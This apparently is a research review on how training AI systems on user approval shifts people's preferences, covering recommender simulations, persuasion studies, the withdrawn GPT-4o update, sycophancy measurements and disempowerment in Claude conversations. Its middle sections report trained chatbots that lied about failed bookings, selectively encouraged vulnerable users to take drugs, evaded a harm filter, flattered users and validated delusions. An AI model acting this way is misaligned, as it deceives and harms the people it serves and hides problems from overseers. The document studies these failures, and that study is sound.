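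Philosophers disagree about whether even human manipulation requires intent. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate by aiming at a result and being reckless about how to get it. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits some "purposefully manipulative" techniques. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a court could infer an AI system's intent from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. On the last ground, a company might be responsible if it knew its feed was making users compulsive and left it running.

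Covertness means that the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change them. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since someone who reads a campaign leaflet knows what it is for and can resist it. Many recommender systems may be covert by default because hardly anyone understands how they work. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, regard covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. A slot machine exploits its players' weaknesses even though its purpose is obvious, and a tutor may improve a child's study habits without the child noticing.

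Harm seems the most important feature but is the hardest to measure. One proposal is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this, researchers need to know how the person would have changed without the action, and Kanwal and Tran note that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life. Some covert influence may also do good. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, mainly because people rarely change a default.

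A definition of manipulation based on harm gives no clear answer in Bob's case, because he would call the influence harmful beforehand and beneficial afterwards. An evaluator can assess whether the influence was covert or bypassed his judgment without deciding which of his two views is right. This is a good reason to define manipulation by those features, although such a definition leaves out influence that is open but damaging.

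### Recommenders and simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that can change its users' preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and started everyone at about the same point. At each step, a simulated user chose an item from a list, then moved towards preferences that the expected recommendations would satisfy better, much as Elster's fox adapted its preferences to what it could get.

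The researchers also made users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. Predictable users could give a recommender more engagement, so it could gain by moving users to those parts. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer horizon. Each number below is the average total value of the items users chose. The columns differ in whose preferences the researchers used to judge those items.

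| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Users' initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the best engagement figures, and a company that looked only at these would have chosen it. But it had moved users far from their starting point and concentrated them in a small region of the circle. What they now chose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

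The last column is a rough estimate of how people would have changed with no recommender trying to engage them. It matters because people's tastes change anyway, and a system that kept everyone exactly as they were would also fail. The third recommender was trained to weight all three measures equally. It got about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-horizon recommender but did much better on the other two measures.

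This experiment shows that a standard training method can find and use an incentive to change preferences, but not how often such incentives exist outside a simulation. The researchers wrote the rule for how the simulated users changed, and they acknowledge choosing a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

Real systems can gain in this way only if they can change people's preferences. Language models can clearly change people's stated views when instructed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews experiments in which models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In other experiments it reviews, models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade.

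In the largest of these studies, published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Models that packed their answers with factual claims were the most persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual made only a small difference, although Sandra Matz and colleagues had earlier found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better than generic ones.

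Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasion tended to make the models less accurate. Rewarding models for changing people's minds therefore produced more false claims, though this was not the aim. Rewarding agreement or donations might have the same side effect.

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) predicted that AI systems could become more persuasive than people. A system can draft many replies and send the most promising one. It doesn't get tired, and it has less of a reputation to lose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, supports the prediction. AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The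 canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in text, since they normally talk to people face to face.

These experiments measure how well a system can persuade people when that is its task. They don't show that a system trained to satisfy users will start persuading them. And a person who changes their mind about a policy after reading new facts may have changed a belief without changing what they care about.

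### What happens when researchers change people's feeds

A system's answers may come to match its users' views even if the system has not changed those views. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They trained two copies of each of three language models on simulated feedback, one copy mostly on feedback from Democrats and the other mostly on feedback from Republicans. The paired copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new political questions on which the parties disagree. In this case the models had moved towards the users. To find out whether a system changes its users, researchers need to assign people to different versions of it at random.

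The largest experiments of this kind were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for more than 20,000 users on each platform. After three months, these users were spending much less time on the platforms, but the change had no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude.

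Critics later pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation, so the standard feed in these experiments may have contained less of it than usual. But in a 2025 study, Naijia Liu and colleagues gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted video recommendations on a site designed to resemble YouTube, and the slanted ones also barely changed people's opinions in the short term.

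Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find that changing people's feeds changed their feelings towards the opposing political party. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to show about 1,250 people more or fewer posts expressing hostility to that party or to democratic norms. After ten days, those shown fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the party on a 100-point scale, and those shown more felt about two points colder.

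Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some questions, such as which policies should have priority and whether the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were acceptable. They did not change party or become more hostile to the other side. Switching the algorithm off did not make people comparably less conservative, partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

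That asymmetry makes the Meta experiments less reassuring, because the researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. The results cannot distinguish an algorithm that never influenced these people from one that changed them a great deal and lastingly, because removing either for three months would show little change.

On balance, a few weeks of a different feed seems to change political attitudes slightly or not at all. But political loyalties are probably among the hardest preferences to change, and a recommender's score depends more directly on people's taste in content. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that taste is easier to change. They showed viewers an arbitrary predicted rating before a television programme, and the viewers' own ratings shifted towards it. A recommender that learned from those ratings would have partly confirmed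 its own predictions.

None of these experiments tested whether a system changes people because its training rewarded it for doing so. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users a recommender with either a short or a long horizon and tracking how their tastes develop. Outside researchers would need the platform's permission, and, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe, companies rarely give it when the findings could damage their reputation.

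## What training on user approval does to language models

Researchers can run this kind of test on simulated users without a platform's permission. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users and recorded what it learned. The evidence about real users comes from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, experiments in which people sought advice about their quarrels, and records of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. None of these sources follows the same model and users from the training signal to its effect on someone's life, so that connection has to be inferred by combining them.

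### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. It uses ratings of single answers, which suits user feedback because users rarely compare two answers to the same question. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until its ratings stopped improving.

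They built four settings in which a responsible answer could earn a worse rating than a harmful one:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
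| Advice about a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | To play down the risks so that they would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model rarely behaved badly except in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. The model learned to lie about bookings without being shown how, because its answers varied at random and the training reinforced whichever ones earned better ratings.

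The model learned all of this in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a short optimisation horizon does not prevent such behaviour. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced little additional harm. The experiment therefore does not support the theory that longer horizons encourage more influence.

### Why a vulnerable minority is enough

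Most people would probably object if a chatbot urged them to take drugs during a therapy-style conversation, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with a mixed population in which as few as 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement.

Suppose 98 out of 100 users reward honest advice and the other two reward encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up. A model that can tell the users apart gets all 100 by encouraging those two and being honest with the rest. Training favours the second model, even though the extra reward is small.

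The trained model gave appropriate advice to most users but encouraged harmful behaviour in vulnerable ones, whom it identified from their background descriptions. Those descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the researchers report that the effect persisted when the descriptions gave no such hint.

This selectivity makes the problem hard to detect. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found little change, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as the original model's. The tests use general questions, which don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

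The researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a developer who reads the reasoning to check for manipulation could find a reassuring explanation instead.

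### Fixes that partly failed

One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when the safe examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might believe the problem had gone away.

Another safeguard was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful, so training continued to reward it.

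In the therapy and political settings, the filter could detect most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to produce them. The researchers think the model generalised from the borderline conversations that passed the filter. None of the versions they tried, including a stricter scale of harm and a written set of principles, worked best in every setting.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

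Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They acknowledge that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic, because its users generally enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure for the simulation and did not intend it as an estimate.

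The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Those models also date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable people, but its developer might also have better filters, so the results don't predict what would happen with a current system.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested a related effect on real people. They used RLHF to train models on reading-comprehension and programming questions, then asked people to judge the answers in limited time. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The stakes were lower than in therapy, but the result shows that human judges can also reward a model for misleading them.

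Feedback from users carries an extra risk because users often tell a chatbot about their health, fears and relationships, and then rate its answers themselves. The model can use this information to tailor flattery as well as help. It usually has no personal information about paid raters, so with them it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

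OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The total reward is the primary score plus the user rating multiplied by a weight, w.

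| Weight on user ratings (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 9.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 13 | 15 |

Training favours candour when the weight w is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above. A developer could raise w several times without noticing a problem, then cross the threshold with one more small increase. Several changes that each looked harmless when tested separately could also cross it together, which is roughly what OpenAI believes happened.

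OpenAI's review process missed the problem for a related reason. It had tried the update on a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and these users seemed to like it. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the test could not show whether those ratings had become a worse guide to good advice. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or ruled out a problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call".

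OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left the company, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

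This is the best-documented case of user approval apparently making a deployed assistant worse, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift, not that it caused it.

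### Other causes of sycophancy

Models were sycophantic before OpenAI added user ratings, so the ratings can't be the only cause. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models tended to repeat a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF did not remove the tendency. Some of the sycophancy may come from the text that models learn to imitate, in which people often agree with whoever they are talking to.

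Comparisons by paid raters can also add to sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that agreement with a user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in one of Anthropic's datasets. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear how much initial training and later feedback each contribute. A developer who stopped training on user ratings would therefore remove only one source of sycophancy.

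### How often models take the user's side

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly by checking whether a model would agree with a false statement. This misses much of the sycophancy that occurs when people ask for personal advice. If a woman writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it has contradicted her words but still told her what she probably hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this broader kind of affirmation social sycophancy.

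They measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, using three sets of messages:

| Messages | Number | Average endorsement by models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48 percentage points above humans | 39% |
| Reddit posts about a conflict, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
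| Statements mentioning harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | 47% | None reported |

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top commenter told the writer to take the rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the writer's intention to clean up was commendable and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

Overall, models affirmed users' actions "49% more" often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, since the differences of 48, 51 and 47 points average about 49, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero. For the advice requests, people endorsed the user's actions 39 per cent of the time and models did so about 87 per cent of the time, which is more than twice as often.

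Only the advice requests allow an ordinary comparison between models and people. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts in which the top comment had condemned the writer. They also made the models choose between two verdicts, so a model that chose at random would have endorsed about half of the writers. The result could therefore reflect poor judgment, leniency or a tendency to please users, although the endorsement rate was slightly higher, at 56 per cent, when the models could answer freely.

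The percentages for the other two sets also leave out most of the answers. An earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the rate is

endorsements / (endorsements + explicit refusals to endorse)

and that it excludes neutral answers and those that help without commenting on the action. For the harmful statements, the typical model gave about 1,430 answers that counted, out of 6,560. If it endorsed 47 per cent of those, it explicitly endorsed roughly one statement in ten. This doesn't mean that the other answers were good, because a chatbot that helps someone draft a deceptive email without comment may encourage them just as much. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of counting such answers, and models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did.

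### How flattering advice affects people

In three experiments with 2,405 American participants, Cheng and colleagues tested how such advice affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

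The numbers below show how much higher or lower the supported group scored than the criticised group on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

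The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three questions, about apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of cases after criticism and 50 per cent after support.

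A warmer tone made no significant difference to these results. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply affected their judgment just as much, so labelling advice as machine-written would probably not solve the problem.

Part of the explanation may be that the supportive chatbot rarely encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot. Yet participants were about as likely to describe it as objective or unbiased (7 per cent did, compared with 8 per cent for the critical chatbot).

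People also rated the quality of the supportive advice 9 to 15 per cent higher. In the experiments on tone and live chat, their trust in the chatbot was 6 to 9 per cent higher, and they were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. These differences are modest, but a company that chose between the two versions based on ratings or expected use would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

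The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral condition. The gap between the groups combines the effect of being supported with the effect of being criticised, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral condition was hard to design because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

This matters most for the real conflicts. Reddit readers had at least agreed that the person in the imagined conflicts was in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants may have been right, in which case a chatbot instructed to condemn them would have given them bad advice and deserved their lower ratings.

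The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation, and did not check whether anyone later apologised or whether a relationship suffered. The experiments show that one-sided advice can change how people see a quarrel, but not how long the change lasts.

### What happened in real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain, the lead authors, worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude; their two co-authors were outside academics and researchers. Anthropic's access made the study possible, but outsiders can't check the conversations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how Claude looks, although the paper reports several unflattering results.

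The researchers use the term "situational disempowerment" for three conditions: a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An assistant could wrongly tell her that the land is scrub. It could pressure her into putting economic growth above nature when she doesn't really believe growth matters more. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

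Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the *potential* for such effects. They looked for assistants confirming doubtful beliefs, users handing over moral judgments, and users handing over personal decisions or actions. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076 per cent rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily. But that rate comes from Claude, and another company's assistant could have a very different one.

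Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. When the assistant distorted a user's picture of reality, it was usually by validating what the user already believed rather than by inventing something new. In some conversations it agreed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against the user, and treated technical glitches as proof.

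In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some people sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that the words did not sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

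The ratings are also uncertain. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment and across subjects.

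When the researchers looked for actual harm, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation above average, while those who had acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs rated it well below average.

This supports the view that approval fails as a measure when people can't see what has gone wrong. Someone who regrets sending a message knows the advice was bad and can say so, but someone who now believes his neighbours are spying on him thinks the assistant helped him discover the truth. His thumbs-up is sincere, and a reward model trained on it would rate responses that confirm such suspicions as helpful.

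Part of the pattern comes from the method, however. The researchers often identified an action as harmful because the user expressed regret, and people who say they regret taking advice tend to rate it badly. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so they don't show that people approved of the harmful part. The same users might have rated a more careful answer at least as highly.

The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

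### A preference model that neither helped nor harmed

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the rest of the training process filters out the effects of high ratings, in which case the ratings would do little damage. They used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-n sampling, which selects the answer that the preference model scores highest from n candidates. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, the selected answers should have been disempowering more often as n grew.

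Selecting answers with the standard preference model made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. A comparison model that always picked a non-disempowering answer when one was available could reduce them, so the candidates included better answers, but the standard model had no strong tendency to select them.

A preference model trained on broader criteria did not reproduce the pattern in users' ratings, which is evidence against the claim that any training on preferences must make an assistant more sycophantic or controlling. But it also didn't correct behaviour that the assistant already had. The prompts were artificial, and the model grading the answers sometimes rated apparently equivalent answers differently, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

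### Do people simply want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues mention a more favourable reading of the high ratings, that people have a robust desire to defer. A man who hates writing difficult emails may be glad to have an assistant write them, and this may fit his values. People often leave decisions to doctors, lawyers and friends. The researchers accept that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and their measure of disempowerment potential includes many cases in which nothing went wrong.

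The transcripts partly support this reading. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received and rarely objected to them. An assistant that refused to say whether a boyfriend's behaviour was acceptable could be unhelpful and patronising.

People who ask an adviser whether they were wrong usually hope for an independent view, even if they would enjoy hearing that they were right. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study called the supportive chatbot objective about as often as the critical one, which suggests that at least some of them thought they were getting an independent view. People who defer to an assistant because they believe it is impartial have not agreed to defer to one that takes their side whatever they did.

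### Can later feedback correct early approval?

People may also like flattery at first and tire of it later. The GPT-4o episode gives this idea some support. A small group of users liked the update in a brief test, but within two days of the full release OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Users can also switch assistants if they decide theirs gives bad advice. A company that measured satisfaction after a month might therefore get a better signal than one that counted same-day ratings.

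This works only if people discover the mistake and connect it with the advice. A traveller misled by a chatbot about a booking will find out at the airport, but a man who never apologised to his brother may not learn that an apology would have ended the quarrel. Most of the Claude users who acted on distorted beliefs were still expressing belief, not regret, when the conversation ended.

Longer studies are less alarming than the worst transcripts, but the two randomised trials of sustained AI use that Sharma and colleagues cite found no clear long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. Neither trial compared a model trained on immediate ratings with one trained on delayed ratings, so they don't test whether later feedback solves the problem.

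### Reducing sycophancy, and how newer models score

Developers can train models to be less sycophantic. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy in several of Google's models by training them on synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to typical conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to the model's system card. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145.

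That substantial reduction shows that training with human feedback does not inevitably produce sycophancy. But OpenAI had to add a signal based on its own view of good behaviour, because users' approval had not been enough. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained that it seemed colder. OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying users and made GPT-5 warmer, and it reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. It may be possible to make a model warm without making it flatter users, but a company that does this has to resist some of what its customers ask for.

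A low score on one test of sycophancy also doesn't guarantee a low score on another. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5. When a user said they planned to keep someone waiting for a video call without explanation, GPT-5 replied that it was "okay to set that boundary", while Google's Gemini replied that the plan was passive-aggressive and could damage the relationship. OpenAI could accurately report that GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o did, even if GPT-5 still endorsed their actions too readily.

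Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Companies have since released several newer generations, so the 2025 averages don't measure the assistants people use in late 2026. A company's claim that its models have improved depends on the prompts and grader it chose. Running the 2025 prompts on the newer models, with the same rules for counting neutral answers, would show whether they endorse users' actions less often. It would not reveal behaviour that a model shows only to a small group of vulnerable users. To find that, testers would have to look in the kinds of conversation the model was trained on.

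## Preferences that harm the person who holds them

Simulated users gave a chatbot a thumbs-up for encouraging them to take drugs, as they had asked it to. A real person who did the same would get what they wanted but quite possibly be worse off. Economists and philosophers have studied such preferences for decades, mainly in smoking, drinking and gambling. They disagree about how common these preferences are and whether other people should intervene.

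### Four sources of harm

People can want something that is bad for them because they are mistaken about it, give the present too much weight, or feel compelled. They can also know about the harm and want the thing anyway.

| Source of harm | Example | What would probably change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | A woman treats an infection with a herbal remedy because she thinks it works as well as an antibiotic | Accurate information |
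| Present bias | A man who planned an early night watches three more episodes | Choosing a day in advance |
| Compulsion | A recovering gambler passes his old betting shop and goes in, thinking as he does so that it is a mistake | Staying away from the shop |
| Knowing choice | A woman gives up work she loves to punish herself for an accident | Perhaps nothing |

In all four cases, the person had a choice and took the harmful option, so a system that learns from behaviour records much the same event each time. To tell the cases apart, it would need information about what each person would have chosen under other conditions.

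A remedy for one of these causes can be useless against another. The gambler already knows the odds, so a leaflet about them won't keep him out of the betting shop. Several causes can also affect the same person. A teenager may start smoking because she underestimates how hard it is to quit, carry on because the harm is far off, and relapse years later when a friend lights up beside her.

### Present bias in numbers

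Suppose that staying up late on Monday to watch a series gives a man 10 points of pleasure that night and 15 points of tiredness on Tuesday. He counts anything after the current day at half its value. On Sunday he halves both, so the tiredness (7.5) outweighs the pleasure (5) and he prefers to go to bed on time. By Monday night he halves only the tiredness, so the pleasure (10) outweighs it and he prefers to stay up.

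- Sunday: (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 15) = −2.5
- Monday: 10 − (0.5 × 15) = +2.5

Suppose a man decides on Sunday not to stay up late on Monday, then on Monday chooses to, although he has learned nothing new. Ordinary impatience, in which he discounts each extra day of delay by the same percentage, would not cause this reversal. Being a day closer would change the size of the late night's net value, but not whether it was positive or negative.

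Now suppose that on Sunday he asks an assistant to lock his video app at eleven on Monday night, and at eleven on Monday he asks it to unlock the app.

| What the assistant does | Pleasure on Monday | Tiredness on Tuesday | Unweighted total | Value to him on Monday night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys Sunday's request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys Monday's request | 10 | −15 | −5 | +2.5 |

If the developer collects ratings on Monday night, training will favour unlocking the app. Over 30 such nights, the man loses 150 points, although he sincerely wanted each late night at the time.

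A weight of 0.5 is extreme, and estimates from experiments are usually much closer to 1. At 0.9, he would reverse his plan only if the harm from the tiredness were between 10 and about 11.1 points, so each mistake would be small. Mild present bias does serious damage mainly when someone faces the same temptation very often, as people do with a phone.

Calling the late nights harmful also assumes that tiredness on Tuesday matters as much as pleasure on Monday. The man takes this view every day except Monday, which is why economists usually judge his welfare by his long-run plan. But his choices alone cannot establish that this is the right way to judge it.

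### Binding oneself in advance

Precommitment means restricting one's future options because one expects to want something different later. The economist Robert Strotz, who analysed it in 1956, compared it to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. People can precommit by removing an option, making it more expensive, or putting someone else in charge of it.

A delay can also work, and it never requires refusing the man anything. If the assistant unlocks the app only with a day's notice, a request on Monday affects Tuesday night. On Monday, he values a late night on Tuesday at −2.5, so he has no reason to make the request.

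Precommitment can harm people because they can't foresee every good reason to change a plan. If an old friend called on Monday night and the conversation was worth 20 points, the man would have approved on Sunday of staying up for it, since (0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 15) = +2.5. A lock on his phone would prevent a conversation he would want on both days. Precommitment also doesn't help people who don't expect their plans to fail, because they won't ask for a lock.

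In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which they deposited their own money and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent signed up. Even so, smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. Precommitment seems to help some people, but most smokers either didn't want it or didn't think they needed it.

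### Is addiction rational?

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions usually result from consistent planning. In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on current consumption, c, and on a stock of past consumption, S. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. If someone smokes 20 cigarettes a day and a tenth of the stock wears off each day, the stock settles at 200.

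A larger stock makes the next cigarette more attractive, but it may also make further smoking more damaging. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. In the main version of the model, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, α_cS measures how much past use increases the appeal of using more now, and −α_SS measures how quickly each addition to the stock becomes more harmful. The condition implies that people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

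The model can explain behaviour that looks irrational. A strong addiction has a critical level of past use, above which consumption rises and below which it falls to zero. A bereavement or a stressful job can push a person above that level, and the addiction can then continue after the stress ends. Someone who drops below the level does best to stop at once, so the model can explain quitting "cold turkey" without assuming weakness of will.

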